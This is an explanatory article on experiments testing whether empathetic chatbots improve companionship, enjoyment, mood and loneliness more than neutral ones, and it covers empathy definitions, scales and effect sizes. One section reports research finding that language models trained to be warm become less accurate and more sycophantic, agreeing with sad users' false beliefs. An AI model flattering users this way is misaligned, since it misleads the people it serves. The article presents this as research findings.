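# Do empathetic chatbots give better companionship and mood than neutral ones? How the experiments test it and what they show

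## The question and what a fair test needs

An empathetic chatbot is one whose replies recognise the user's feelings and respond with understanding or concern, whether or not the program feels anything. Since the early 2000s, researchers have compared such chatbots with neutral ones, which do the same job without the emotional replies, by asking users to rate the company, the conversation and their own mood. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

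Suppose someone joins an online group and posts a short introduction, which gets almost no "likes" while other members' posts get many. A chatbot asks how it went, and they say it went badly. One version replies, "I'm sorry that this happened to you." The other replies, "Thank you for your feedback." Both replies are taken from *Effectiveness of an Empathic Chatbot in Combating Adverse Effects of Social Exclusion* (de Gennaro, Krumhuber and Lucas, 2020), which tested a chatbot called Rose on people in roughly this position. Does the first reply help the person more than the second, and how could we tell?

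### Why a machine's sympathy might work

The idea that it could goes back to ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s. Users typed to it on a typewriter connected to the computer, and it typed back. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains how the program worked so that it would no longer seem magical. The program scanned each sentence for keywords, swapped "I" for "you", and fitted the result to a template. One template looked for "you are" followed at some point by "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick", and the program copied whichever word it found into a stock phrase. A user who typed that her boyfriend said she was depressed much of the time got back "I am sorry to hear you are depressed". This is very close to the sympathetic reply in the example above, and the program needed only a short list of words and a stock phrase to produce it.

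Weizenbaum reported that some people who tried ELIZA were "very hard to convince" that it was not human. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes others who wanted privacy to confide in it. Weizenbaum thought most of the apparent understanding came from the users. He had given the program the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can get away with seeming to know nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the remark has a purpose. The patient supplies the insight, credits the therapist with it, and comes away with what Weizenbaum called a "sense of being heard and understood".

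Thirty years later, Reeves and Nass (1996) offered a broader explanation in *The Media Equation*. They argued that people automatically apply the rules of social life to computers and television, even though they know the machines are not people. They reasoned that for nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain never developed a separate response to things that only seem to be people. They tested this by taking findings about how people treat each other and checking whether they still held when a computer replaced one of the people.

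Their best-known case concerns politeness. People give kinder feedback when the person they are judging asks for it than when a third party does. Reeves and Nass had 22 experienced computer users each learn twenty facts from a text-only computer, which then tested them and told them it had done a great job. Half of them rated the computer on that same machine, and the other half rated it on a second machine across the room. Those who answered on the same machine gave it higher marks on twenty of twenty-two adjectives, and their answers varied less. Afterwards, all of them denied that they would ever flatter a computer. If people are polite even to a text-only computer, it is reasonable to guess that kind words from one might comfort them too. The result is also a warning for anyone testing chatbots, since people may give a chatbot higher ratings out of politeness when it collects the ratings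 itself.

The politeness effect has not held up well for desktop computers, where it was first found. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the version of the experiment that Nass and colleagues published in 1994 (CASA stands for "computers are social actors", another name for the same idea). The 1994 experiment had ten people in each group, and the average ratings were 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on a different one. Heyselaar tested 132 people and got 5.7 on both. Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology socially only while it is new, though participants used to cloud computing may also have assumed that the two computers shared their answers, and so been polite to both. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect, while people aged 43 to 51 still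 do. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the effect applies to chatbots built on large language models, because they are newer than desktop computers and give off far more social cues. That prediction concerns social responses in general, so a separate experiment is needed to test whether a sympathetic sentence from a chatbot helps someone who is hurt.

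### Companionship, enjoyment, mood and loneliness

"Help" can mean several things here, and people who write about chatbots often run them together.

Perceived companionship is how much users see the chatbot as friendly company, usually measured with a questionnaire about friendship or closeness. Enjoyment is how fun, engaging and worth repeating they found the conversation. Mood is how good or bad they feel at the moment, and it can change within minutes. Loneliness is the feeling of having less company or closeness than one wants. It depends on the rest of a person's life, so it tends to change slowly or not at all.

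A student could rate a chatbot highly and go to bed in a better mood after chatting with it every evening, yet still have nobody to sit with at lunch. In a University of British Columbia study, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either chatting daily with "Sam", a chatbot set up as a caring friend, texting a randomly chosen fellow student, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling. But between the start and day 15, loneliness fell by about 2% in both of those groups, compared with about 9% among the students who texted each other, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

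Similarly, people can enjoy a chatbot without their wellbeing improving. Kirk and colleagues had people talk to a language model every weekday for four weeks. On 100-point scales, those with a warmer version rated it about 7 points more engaging and 5 points more likeable than those with a colder one. The month of use had no discernible benefit for their psychosocial health.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites contrary experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did, with some relief over a week as well as right after a chat. It also raises two doubts about the student trial: the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The results may differ partly because researchers ask about loneliness at different times. Ruo-Ning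 Li, who led the student trial, told 404 Media that people do feel better when asked about loneliness right after the chat. A loneliness question asked then is probably close to a question about mood.

### How to read the experiments

Comparing people who already use a warm chatbot with people who don't can't show whether the chatbot's warmth caused any difference between them. Another study from the same laboratory, also reported by 404 Media, followed more than 2,000 people for a year. Heavier chatbot use predicted more loneliness later, and more loneliness predicted heavier use later. Dunigan Folk, one of its authors, cautioned that other changes in people's lives could be driving both. Random assignment deals with this problem by letting chance decide who gets which version, so that the groups are alike on average in loneliness, age, fondness for gadgets and everything else, including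 things nobody measured.

The control condition is what the other group gets. Someone who has just been snubbed by strangers will probably feel somewhat better in ten minutes whatever happens, so a rise in mood after a chat proves little. The control group recovers too, so researchers compare how much each group's mood improves. Comparing Sam with a journal tests whether a supportive chatbot works better than writing a sentence. It cannot show whether Sam's empathy mattered, because the two conditions differed in almost everything. A test of empathy needs a chatbot as the control too.

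Now suppose people who got the sympathetic reply average 4.5 on a seven-point mood question and people who got the neutral one average 4.0. Whether half a point is a lot depends on how much people differ from one another anyway. The effect size d, also known as Cohen's d, takes this into account:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two group averages. The divisor s is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average of their group. Researchers pool it across the two groups:

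s = √( [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) )

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations in each group. If s is 1 point, the half-point gap gives d = 0.5. If scores are more scattered and s is 2 points, the same gap gives only 0.25. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A more intuitive way to read these (for scores that follow a bell curve) is to pick one person at random from each group and see who is in the better mood. With no effect it is the person with the empathetic chatbot 50 times in 100. At d = 0.2 that becomes 56, at 0.5 it is 64, and at 0.8 it is 71. So even after a "large" effect, plenty of people with the neutral version feel better than plenty of people with the empathetic one.

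A gap can also arise by chance, for example if more of the cheerful people happened to land in one group. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two versions really worked equally well. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A p of 0.04 does not mean there is a 4% chance that the versions work equally well. Nor does p measure the size of the effect, since a trivial effect will produce a tiny p if enough people take part. In Heyselaar's politeness experiment, d was −0.03 and p was 0.852, so if it makes no difference which computer asks the questions, about 85 in 100 such experiments would find a gap at least that large.

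A 95% confidence interval gives a range of effect sizes that are reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers reran an experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. For Heyselaar's experiment, with 74 people in one group and 58 in the other, the interval for d runs from about −0.4 to 0.3. This excludes an effect close to the 1994 one, a d of about 1.6, but not a small effect.

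Intervals matter most when the trials are few. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. It had three trials on loneliness, with 95 people using an AI agent and 95 in control groups. The pooled effect was −0.67 (on a version of d corrected for small samples), which would be a sizeable drop in loneliness, but the interval ran from −2.57 to 1.23, from an enormous benefit to serious harm. The three trials therefore don't settle whether the agents reduce loneliness, nor do they show that the agents have no effect.

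Heyselaar calculated that an experiment needs 128 people, 64 in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect. With ten people in each group, the chance is below one in five, and the small studies that do reach significance tend to be the ones where luck exaggerated the effect.

### The steps of a fair test

Testing whether a chatbot that says "I'm sorry that this happened to you" does more for people than one that says "Thank you for your feedback" takes seven steps, and a mistake in any of them can invalidate the result.

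1. Decide what counts as empathy, since understanding a feeling, sharing it and being sorry about it are different things, and build two versions of the chatbot that differ in that and as little else as possible.
2. Check that users notice. If people find the two versions equally caring, a failure to find any benefit reveals nothing about empathy.
3. Measure companionship and enjoyment, with questions that keep the two apart.
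4. Measure mood, preferably after something has lowered it. Researchers often stage a mild social exclusion for this, in a game or on a mock social media page.
5. Choose the comparison. A silent screen, a questionnaire, a neutral chatbot and a human being each answer a different question.
6. Allow for what users know about the speaker, because the same sentence may land differently when the reader knows that a machine wrote it.
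7. Follow users for weeks, long enough for the novelty to wear off and for loneliness to change if it is going to.

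## Deciding what counts as empathy and building the two versions

Psychologists don't agree on a definition of empathy. Paiva, Leite and colleagues (2017), in *Empathy in Virtual Agents and Robots*, sort definitions into three groups: feeling something in response to another person's emotion, understanding that emotion, and doing both. Anyone building an empathetic chatbot has to choose among them, because each requires the chatbot to say different things.

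### Kinds of empathy

Most chatbot experiments use one or more of four kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means showing that one understands what another person feels and why. Affective empathy means expressing a feeling that matches or responds to theirs. Sympathy means expressing concern or sorrow for someone without claiming to share the feeling. Practical help means offering to do something about the problem, and *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots* (Seitz, 2024) counts it as a behavioural form of empathy. Other lists differ. *SENSE-7* (2025) adds instrumental and exploratory empathy to the cognitive and affective kinds, and treats all of them as behaviours that an observer can see in the conversation.

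Cognitive and affective empathy are fairly easy to tell apart face to face. Someone who tears up when a friend cries is showing affective empathy, which takes no thought. A written reply always takes some thought, because the writer has to understand the message before answering it, so "I can really empathize with your fears" could be either kind. Seitz abandoned the distinction for written replies and put both kinds in one category, "feeling with" the user, separate from sympathy, or "feeling for" the user.

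Many experimenters did not try to separate the kinds of empathy. Of the eight earlier experiments on empathetic agents that Seitz lists, seven used sympathy, usually mixed with other cues such as facial expressions or emojis, and only one compared different kinds. Seitz describes Rose, the chatbot that de Gennaro and colleagues tested on people who had been excluded, as using sympathy and emojis. So a good result for an "empathetic" chatbot is often evidence about sympathetic phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear that", and may be only weak evidence about the other kinds.

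### Reading the user, then replying

Designers usually think of machine empathy as two stages, in which the program infers what the user is feeling and then produces a suitable reply. Paiva and colleagues describe a further process in people, which governs how strongly they respond. It depends on how intense the other person's emotion is, how close the two people are, the situation, and the responder's own mood. A chatbot's designer also has to decide how strongly the program should respond, for example how sorry it should sound about a post that got few likes compared with a bereavement.

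ELIZA handled both stages with a single keyword template. A chatbot with menus hardly needs the first stage, because a user who presses a button marked "badly" has already said how they feel, so the experiment tests only the reply. A chatbot built on a large language model usually does both stages at once, and when it replies badly it can be hard to tell whether it misread the user or read them correctly and chose the wrong words.

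Cramer and colleagues' *Effects of (in)accurate empathy and situational valence on attitudes towards robots* (2010) showed 133 people videos of a robot with a person. The person's situation was either good or bad, and the robot's response fitted the person's feelings, was neutral, or clashed with them. Viewers trusted the robot less when its response clashed. Oddly, in the bad situations, they credited the robot with more empathic ability when it responded as if things were going well.

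The questionnaire may explain this. The doctoral thesis *People's responses to autonomous and adaptive systems* (Cramer, 2010) prints the questions for a video study of this kind. The items for empathic ability cover whether the robot was patient, cared, and tried to keep the person from worrying. A robot that stays cheerful at a bad moment could score well on the last of these. It is also easier to forgive a cheerful robot when somebody else is having the bad moment, and a person who has just been ignored by a whole group might be less generous.

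### Can a machine only display empathy?

One objection is that a machine has no empathy to express. Klein, Moon and Picard, who studied emotional support from a computer during a frustrating game, acknowledged in 2002 that "the computer is incapable of truly feeling anything the user might feel" (quoted in Seitz). If empathy requires feeling, "empathetic chatbot" is a misnomer, and a chatbot that writes "that makes me sad too" misleads its user.

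The experiments vary a chatbot's words and measure how they affect the person reading them. The words can affect people whether or not the chatbot feels anything. Schmidmaier et al. (2025) tested this with 188 people and a chatbot for mental health support. People rated the chatbot 14.7% more empathetic when it displayed "internal" cognitive and affective reactions, which a language model had generated. The higher rating shows that the display changed how people saw the chatbot, but it isn't evidence about whether the chatbot had any inner reactions.

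These experiments can't settle the ethical question of whether a chatbot's display of empathy is honest, but they can test whether users find the display fake and think less of the chatbot for it.

### One message, several replies

Go back to the person whose introduction got almost no likes. Suppose they write to the chatbot: "Almost nobody liked my introduction. Everyone else's got loads." Possible replies include:

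- Neutral: "Thank you. I have noted your answer."
- Sympathetic: "I'm sorry your introduction got so little attention."
- Cognitively empathetic: "You probably feel left out, because everyone else got likes and you didn't."
- Affectively empathetic: "Ouch, that makes me sad too."
- Practically helpful: "Would you like help writing a second post?"

These replies differ in more than empathy. The cognitively empathetic reply is longer than the neutral one (13 words versus 7) and, unlike it, shows that the program took in the details of the message. It also includes a guess about the user's feelings that could be wrong, since the user might be more annoyed than hurt. The affectively empathetic reply makes a claim about the chatbot itself. The offer of help includes a question, which invites the user to keep talking.

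If people prefer the cognitively empathetic reply to the neutral one, they may just like being listened to. A better control would be "Noted: your introduction got few likes, and everyone else's got a lot more," which also has 13 words and repeats the same details but doesn't mention feelings. It sounds a bit strange, which is a common problem with neutral versions. The more closely an experimenter matches them to the empathetic version, the less they sound like something a person would say, and people may then prefer the empathetic chatbot because the neutral one sounds unnatural.

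Cramer's thesis quotes messages from another experiment, in which a system sent them to people searching a building for chemical containers. One plain message read "Entered value is within safe limits." The empathetic version began "Don't worry" and ended "This must feel reassuring", and had 14 words to the plain version's 6. Other empathetic messages added "please" and apologies for interrupting. When someone found a container, the plain system always sent the same sentence, while the empathetic one varied its messages and sometimes included praise such as "Good job". The empathetic system was therefore also more polite, talkative, varied and complimentary, and any of these differences could make people like it more.

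### Does the kind of empathy matter?

*Should Machines Express Sympathy and Empathy?* (Liu and Sundar, 2018) compared four versions of a chatbot that gave medical information about a sensitive personal problem. One version gave only advice, and the others added sympathy, cognitive empathy or affective empathy. In the first experiment, 158 people read a dialogue between the chatbot and a user. In the second, 88 people talked to a working chatbot. People favoured the versions that expressed sympathy or empathy over the advice-only version.

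Penn State's account of the second experiment, *Empathetic machines favored by skeptics but might creep out believers*, adds that sympathy and affective empathy worked best and that cognitive empathy "did not quite work". Sundar thought cognitive empathy came across as detached, which is how people expect machines to be. Most participants did not believe that machines could have emotions, and Liu thought they took the kind words as courtesies. Participants who thought machines might have emotions reacted badly to the same words. This makes it harder to argue that people need to believe in a chatbot's feelings to benefit from its sympathy.

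The evidence for ranking the three kinds is weak. With 88 people and four versions, there were about 22 people per version, far too few to detect a medium effect reliably. The labels are also unclear. Penn State's example of affective empathy is "I understand your anxiety about the situation", and its example of cognitive empathy is "That issue can be quite disturbing". By the definitions above, the first is cognitive empathy, since it shows understanding of a feeling and its cause but expresses no feeling of the chatbot's own. Liu and Sundar may instead have found that people prefer a reply about themselves to a reply about their problem.

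In a newer experiment, *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied the amounts of cognitive and affective empathy independently. They recruited 115 people, mostly students, and assigned 57 of them to a chatbot with adjustable empathy. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 model, with instructions to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of each kind. Each person had two short interactions with each of the nine combinations and rated it on seven-point scales before moving to the next. The table gives the change in the average rating when one kind of empathy went from minimal to maximal.

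| Rating | More affective empathy | More cognitive empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | +0.49 | +0.37 |
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.27 | +0.24 |
| Trust | no clear change | +0.50 |
| Usefulness | no clear change | +0.87 |
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.32 |
| Competence | no clear change | +0.80 |
| "Shared your feelings" | +0.90 | no clear change |
| "Could take your perspective" | +0.46 | +0.31 |

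Both kinds of empathy made the chatbot seem a little closer and more human, but only cognitive empathy made it more trusted and useful. Nearly all of the gain came from raising empathy from minimal to medium.

The last two rows complicate this, because asking for more affective empathy raised people's ratings of the chatbot's cognitive empathy by 0.46 points, while asking for more cognitive empathy raised them by only 0.31. The cognitive instruction had a much bigger effect on how competent the chatbot seemed. A model told to take the user's perspective probably gives better answers, which would explain the gains in trust and usefulness even if empathy had no effect. Kadambi and colleagues also list "sympathy" as another name for cognitive empathy, while Liu and Sundar treat sympathy as separate, so the two experiments can't be compared directly.

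The topic of conversation also matters. Kadambi and colleagues assigned each person a subject to discuss, and 28 of the 57 got biology or nineteenth-century American history, where it's hard for a chatbot to show much empathy. Only nine got relationship advice. People who discussed relationships or a healthy lifestyle rated the chatbot 3.38 on sharing their feelings, compared with 2.63 among those who discussed biology or history. An experiment in which everyone had just had a bad experience might find bigger effects.

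### Warmer but less genuine

Seitz tested whether users find machine empathy fake. Participants imagined having a chest pain that spread to their arms, and then described the symptoms to a chatbot on a made-up health website. The chatbot followed a script, and participants answered with buttons where possible. The script had four versions: a control, and three others that were identical to it except for three or four added lines per conversation. The "feeling with" version added lines such as "I can well understand your concerns", the sympathetic version added lines such as "I feel sorry for you", and the helpful version added lines such as "I will give my best to help you".

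The first study had 355 participants. In the second, with 345, the chatbot had a name, Jan, and a photograph of a doctor. In the third, 361 people watched a video of nearly the same conversations, but with a human doctor typing the replies. Participants rated how warm the speaker was and how authentic, meaning that the speaker didn't seem to be faking its identity or behaviour to please them.

| Version | Chatbot: warmth | Chatbot: authenticity | "Jan": warmth | "Jan": authenticity | Human doctor: warmth | Human doctor: authenticity |
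|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | 4.22 | 5.45 | 4.57 | 4.97 | 5.17 | 5.08 |
| Practical help | 4.78 | 4.90 | 5.03 | 4.82 | 5.54 | 5.02 |
| Feeling with | 4.91 | 4.42 | 5.06 | 4.19 | 5.59 | 5.20 |
| Sympathy | 4.94 | 4.55 | 4.96 | 4.22 | 5.71 | 4.96 |

Every kind of empathy made every speaker seem warmer. Sympathy and "feeling with" also made both chatbots seem less authentic, but not the human doctor. Offers of help reduced the plain chatbot's perceived authenticity by less, and did not significantly reduce that of Jan, the chatbot with a name and a face. Overall, though, Jan scored lower for authenticity than the plain chatbot had.

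Seitz then estimated how these ratings related to people's willingness to trust the chatbot. In the first study, one extra point of warmth went with 0.36 points more trust, and one extra point of authenticity with 0.28 points more. Sympathy raised warmth by 0.71 and lowered authenticity by 0.90, so its expected effects on trust are:

through warmth: 0.71 × 0.36 ≈ +0.26

through authenticity: −0.90 × 0.28 ≈ −0.25

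These almost exactly cancel, and the four versions did not differ in trust (p > 0.89) or in how willing people were to use the chatbot.

The third study doesn't fit this explanation well. The human doctor's empathy raised warmth without reducing authenticity, so trust should have gone up, but it did not (again p > 0.89). Something other than a loss of authenticity must have held trust down in that study, and it may have done the same with the chatbots. The links between warmth, authenticity and trust are also only correlations, because the experiments randomized which script people got but not how warm or authentic they found it.

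People can find a chatbot warm without finding it genuine, so experiments on companionship and mood should ask about both. Seitz did not measure companionship or mood, and the participants were not really in pain. Someone who has actually been hurt might care more or less about whether the sympathy is authentic.

### Ways of producing the two versions

Seitz's method, a fixed script, gives the experimenter the most control. Everyone in a group sees the same words, and the two versions can share every line except the empathetic ones. Those extra lines make the empathetic version a few sentences longer unless the experimenter pads the neutral one. Users answer with buttons, so the program can't misinterpret typed replies. But a user who can only press "badly" can't explain what happened, so the chatbot can't respond to it. A scripted test may therefore miss much of what people value in a modern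 chatbot.

With a large language model, the easiest way to build the two versions is to use a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. Kadambi and colleagues used a prompt that defined the two kinds of empathy, told the model to answer the user's question, and limited each reply to eight sentences. The limit prevents very long replies but doesn't make them equally long, and the instruction to be empathetic may change the advice, the number of questions and the level of detail along with the tone. Each participant also gets a different conversation, so it is sensible to save all the conversations and compare the two versions on these features afterwards.

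Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model itself by training it on examples of the desired style. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*), found that this changes much more than style. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to make the 3,667 replies warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

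On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals', which were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. When the question came with a statement that the user was sad, the gap grew to 11.9 points. When the user also stated a false belief, such as that the Earth is flat, the warm models were more likely than the originals to agree with it. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest did worse on the knowledge test. Those tests would therefore mostly not have revealed the problem.

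Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' lower accuracy. The warm models wrote shorter replies (an average of 734 characters, against 877), and shorter replies tended to be less accurate, but adjusting for length narrowed the gap only to 7.0 points. They also trained three of the models on "cold" rewrites of the same conversations, which were direct and unemotional. The cold models were at least as accurate as the originals, or nearly so, which suggests that warmth, rather than the training itself, lowered accuracy. All five models date from 2024, and newer models or better training methods might avoid the trade-off between warmth and accuracy.

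This is a serious problem for a comparison of empathetic and neutral chatbots, especially one that starts by making people feel bad. Suppose the ignored user writes, "I think everyone in the group hates me." A chatbot trained to be warm may be more likely to agree as well as to say it is sorry. Agreement might make the user feel understood and raise the chatbot's ratings, or it might confirm the gloomy belief and lower the user's mood. Either way, the experimenter would wrongly attribute the effect to empathy. Training the neutral version on cold rewrites of the same conversations makes the two chatbots' training more alike, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the cold models were still more accurate than the warm ones.

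Asking for warmth in a system prompt can also reduce accuracy. When Ibrahim and colleagues did this, the drop was smaller and less consistent than when they trained models to be warm, but accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another when the question contained a false belief. The trial by Kirk and colleagues used steering vectors, which push a model's internal activity towards warmth or coldness by an adjustable amount. With any of these methods, experimenters can test both versions on questions with known answers, including some in which the user is sad and wrong, before showing either to participants.

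## Checking whether users notice the empathy

Users may not notice that one version of a chatbot is more empathetic than the other, so experimenters run a manipulation check to measure whether they did. They can ask users how much empathy they received, which measures perceived empathy, or score the text of the chatbot's replies, which measures expressed empathy. The two measures often give different results.

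### Asking users

Researchers used to measure a machine's empathy by rewording a questionnaire about human empathy, for example by replacing "the therapist" with "the system". Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024) wrote a new questionnaire in *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)* because they thought people might judge a machine's empathy differently from a person's.

PETS has ten statements, and users rate their agreement with each on a slider from 0 to 100. Six cover emotional responsiveness, such as "The system considered my mental state" and "The system sympathized with me". The other four cover understanding and trust, such as "The system understood my goals" and "I trusted the system".

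Schmidmaier and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and turned what they said into 100 candidate statements. Eight other experts rated each statement for relevance, which eliminated 55, and a focus group cut the rest to 38. Then 324 people each read or listened to one of 18 stories about using a machine and rated the machine on all 38 statements. The stories came in pairs. In one pair, a nervous patient in a waiting room meets either a robot that offers comfort or a kiosk that collects information for the appointment. The researchers used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to rate alike, to identify the two groups and drop the weaker statements. They tested a 12-statement version on 200 new people, removed two more statements, and tested the remaining 10 on another 100 people.

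People answered the ten statements very consistently (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.96). When 51 people repeated the ratings twelve weeks later, their two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. People also rated the empathetic machines much higher than the functional ones (d = 2.12).

That d is very large, but the machines were also very different. In one of the final comparisons, people watched a video of either a robot that talks, blushes and encourages the user during a board game, or a phone app for logging moves. Nobody in these studies used any of the machines. Two chatbots that differ by three or four sentences are much harder to tell apart, and I would not assume PETS separates them as well.

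Another problem is that trust is part of the scale, so a correlation between PETS scores and trust in the chatbot partly reflects this overlap. PETS also overlaps with mood, since one of its statements is "The system supported me in coping with an emotional situation". It overlaps less with companionship, because the experts and the focus group removed "The system helped me combat loneliness" and "The system would be a great companion in my everyday life". Schmidmaier, Schöberl and colleagues (2025) provide a German version in *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*.

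Charrier and colleagues published an older questionnaire for robots, the Robot's Perceived Empathy scale (RoPE), in 2019. Some of its statements concern understanding ("the robot cares about my feelings") and others the response ("the robot comforts me when I am upset"). Several are worded negatively, such as "the robot does not understand me", so someone who politely agrees with everything won't get a high score. PETS has no negative statements, so its scores could be too high if people are polite to chatbots.

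There is much less evidence that RoPE works, though. It meets five of the 13 criteria for a well-made questionnaire listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Robotic perceived empathy (RoPE scale)* (2024). Charrier and colleagues did not report a factor analysis, a measure of reliability or a test of validity. RoPE may still measure perceived empathy, but experimenters who rely on it are largely assuming that it does.

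### Scoring the replies

The best-known method for scoring text is EPITOME, which Sharma and colleagues published in 2020. They developed it for written support between strangers online, such as mental health discussions on Reddit. A coder gives each reply 0 (none), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) on three scales:

- Emotional reactions: expressing warmth, compassion or concern.
- Interpretations: communicating an understanding of the other person's feelings and experiences.
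- Explorations: asking about feelings and experiences that the person hasn't spelled out.

Suppose the person whose introduction got almost no likes receives this reply: "That makes me sad to hear. You must feel left out. What happened?" The first sentence names an emotion, so it would probably score 2 for emotional reactions. The second names a specific feeling and would score 2 for interpretations. "What happened?" is a general question, so it would score 1 for explorations, while the more specific "Are you feeling alone in the group?" would score 2.

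The sympathetic line from de Gennaro and colleagues' chatbot, "I'm sorry that this happened to you", would score only for emotional reactions. The neutral "Thank you for your feedback" would score zero on all three scales.

Coders, whether people or software, can score every reply in an experiment and have no reason to be polite to the chatbot. But they can't tell whether the chatbot guessed the user's feelings correctly. If the user was annoyed rather than hurt, a coder still gives "You must feel left out" a 2, while the user thinks the chatbot has missed the point. Coders are also looking for empathy, while a user who wants advice may not be thinking about it at all.

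### A coach whose empathy went unnoticed

This seems to have happened in an experiment by Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*. They built three versions of a WhatsApp chatbot that coaches people to be more physically active. All three ran on GPT-4o, remembered earlier conversations, gave personal advice and suggested short exercises for stress. The non-empathetic version had instructions not to express empathy. The standard version's instructions allowed empathy, and it relied on the model's default behavior. The empathetic version also had a component that looked for cues such as "I could have done better" and gave the model guidance on how to respond, based on health professionals' replies to similar messages.

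Participants talked to the chatbot every two days for six weeks. The version changed each week, so each person would get all three versions twice, and different groups started with different versions. Of the 33 people who started the study, 16 dropped out before trying all three versions. Li and colleagues excluded four more, mostly for patchy survey answers, which left 13.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 237 conversations for expressed empathy on the three EPITOME scales. The non-empathetic chatbot scored significantly lower than the other two on all three. The standard and empathetic versions did not differ significantly, so the scoring detected little effect from the empathetic version's extra component.

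The participants mostly did not notice the differences in empathy. Some rated the non-empathetic chatbot as the most empathetic of the three, although the researchers thought it was obviously the least. In exit interviews with nine participants, many said they had not noticed any difference. One "did not really care about it being empathetic", since the point was to exercise more. The table shows average ratings and step counts.

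| Measure | Non-empathetic | Standard | Empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| How empathetic the chatbot was | 4.62 | 4.79 | 4.96 |
| Enjoyment of chatting | 3.86 | 3.64 | 3.70 |
| Help in relieving stress | 3.72 | 3.36 | 3.22 |
| Intention to follow the advice | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Confidence in being able to follow it | 4.22 | 4.26 | 4.13 |
| Usefulness of the advice | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |
| Steps per day | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |

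None of these differences is statistically significant. The non-empathetic chatbot did slightly better on most ratings, and a pilot study with 21 other people gave a similar result for enjoyment.

Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that empathy helped without people noticing it, just as a pleasant tone of voice can make advice more persuasive. They give three pieces of evidence, none of which I find strong.

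Participants' intention to follow the advice and their confidence that they could do so rose faster with the empathetic version than with the non-empathetic one, by 0.011 points a day on a five-point scale, which would add up to almost half a point over six weeks. But the p-values were 0.031 and 0.047, and the researchers ran many tests, so one or two such results could easily be due to chance.

Second, fewer people dropped out while using the empathetic chatbot. Of the 18 who left early, nine had last talked to the non-empathetic version, six to the standard one and three to the empathetic one. If people were equally likely to leave with any version, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time.

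Third, conversations with higher scores for emotional reactions tended to get better ratings for usefulness, intention and confidence. The correlations were weak (between 0.14 and 0.25), and the user's own behavior could explain them. Someone who has just gone for a long walk gives the chatbot a reason to respond warmly, and is probably also more inclined to follow its advice.

Thirteen people are too few to show whether the empathetic version had benefits that users didn't notice. The participants' comments are more useful. One said that the empathetic version seemed to be listening, which made its suggestions easier to take. Another liked it when relaxed but found its questions overwhelming when very stressed. One called the chatbot "genuine" because it remembered what they had told it. All three versions had a memory, so people who count being remembered as a form of empathy could reasonably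 rate the non-empathetic version highly.

People in this setting also weren't looking for empathy. Among the 106 who filled in the initial survey, more wanted a direct coach than an empathetic one. Someone who has just been ignored by a group of strangers might pay more attention to a kind reply.

### Good conversation, less empathy

Perceived and expressed empathy also did not match in a comparison of chatbots with people. *The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 155 text conversations in which paid online workers discussed a news article they had read and written about. Their partner was another worker in 59 conversations and a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in the other 96. The chatbot's instructions were to act like "a highly empathetic person", in no more than two sentences at a time and without apologising too much. Its messages began with "Bot:", so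 people could tell it was a chatbot.

Afterwards, people rated how empathetic their partner was and how close they felt to them. Liu and colleagues also ran software that scores text on the three EPITOME scales, and asked GPT-4o to rate the empathy in each conversation without telling it which partners were chatbots.

| Measure | Human partner | Chatbot | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
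| User rating: genuine empathy (1–7) | 5.42 | 4.04 | Yes |
| User rating: shared my emotions (0–4) | 2.37 | 1.62 | Yes |
| User rating: saw my point of view (0–4) | 2.66 | 2.33 | Yes |
| User rating: closeness (1–6) | 4.23 | 4.28 | No |
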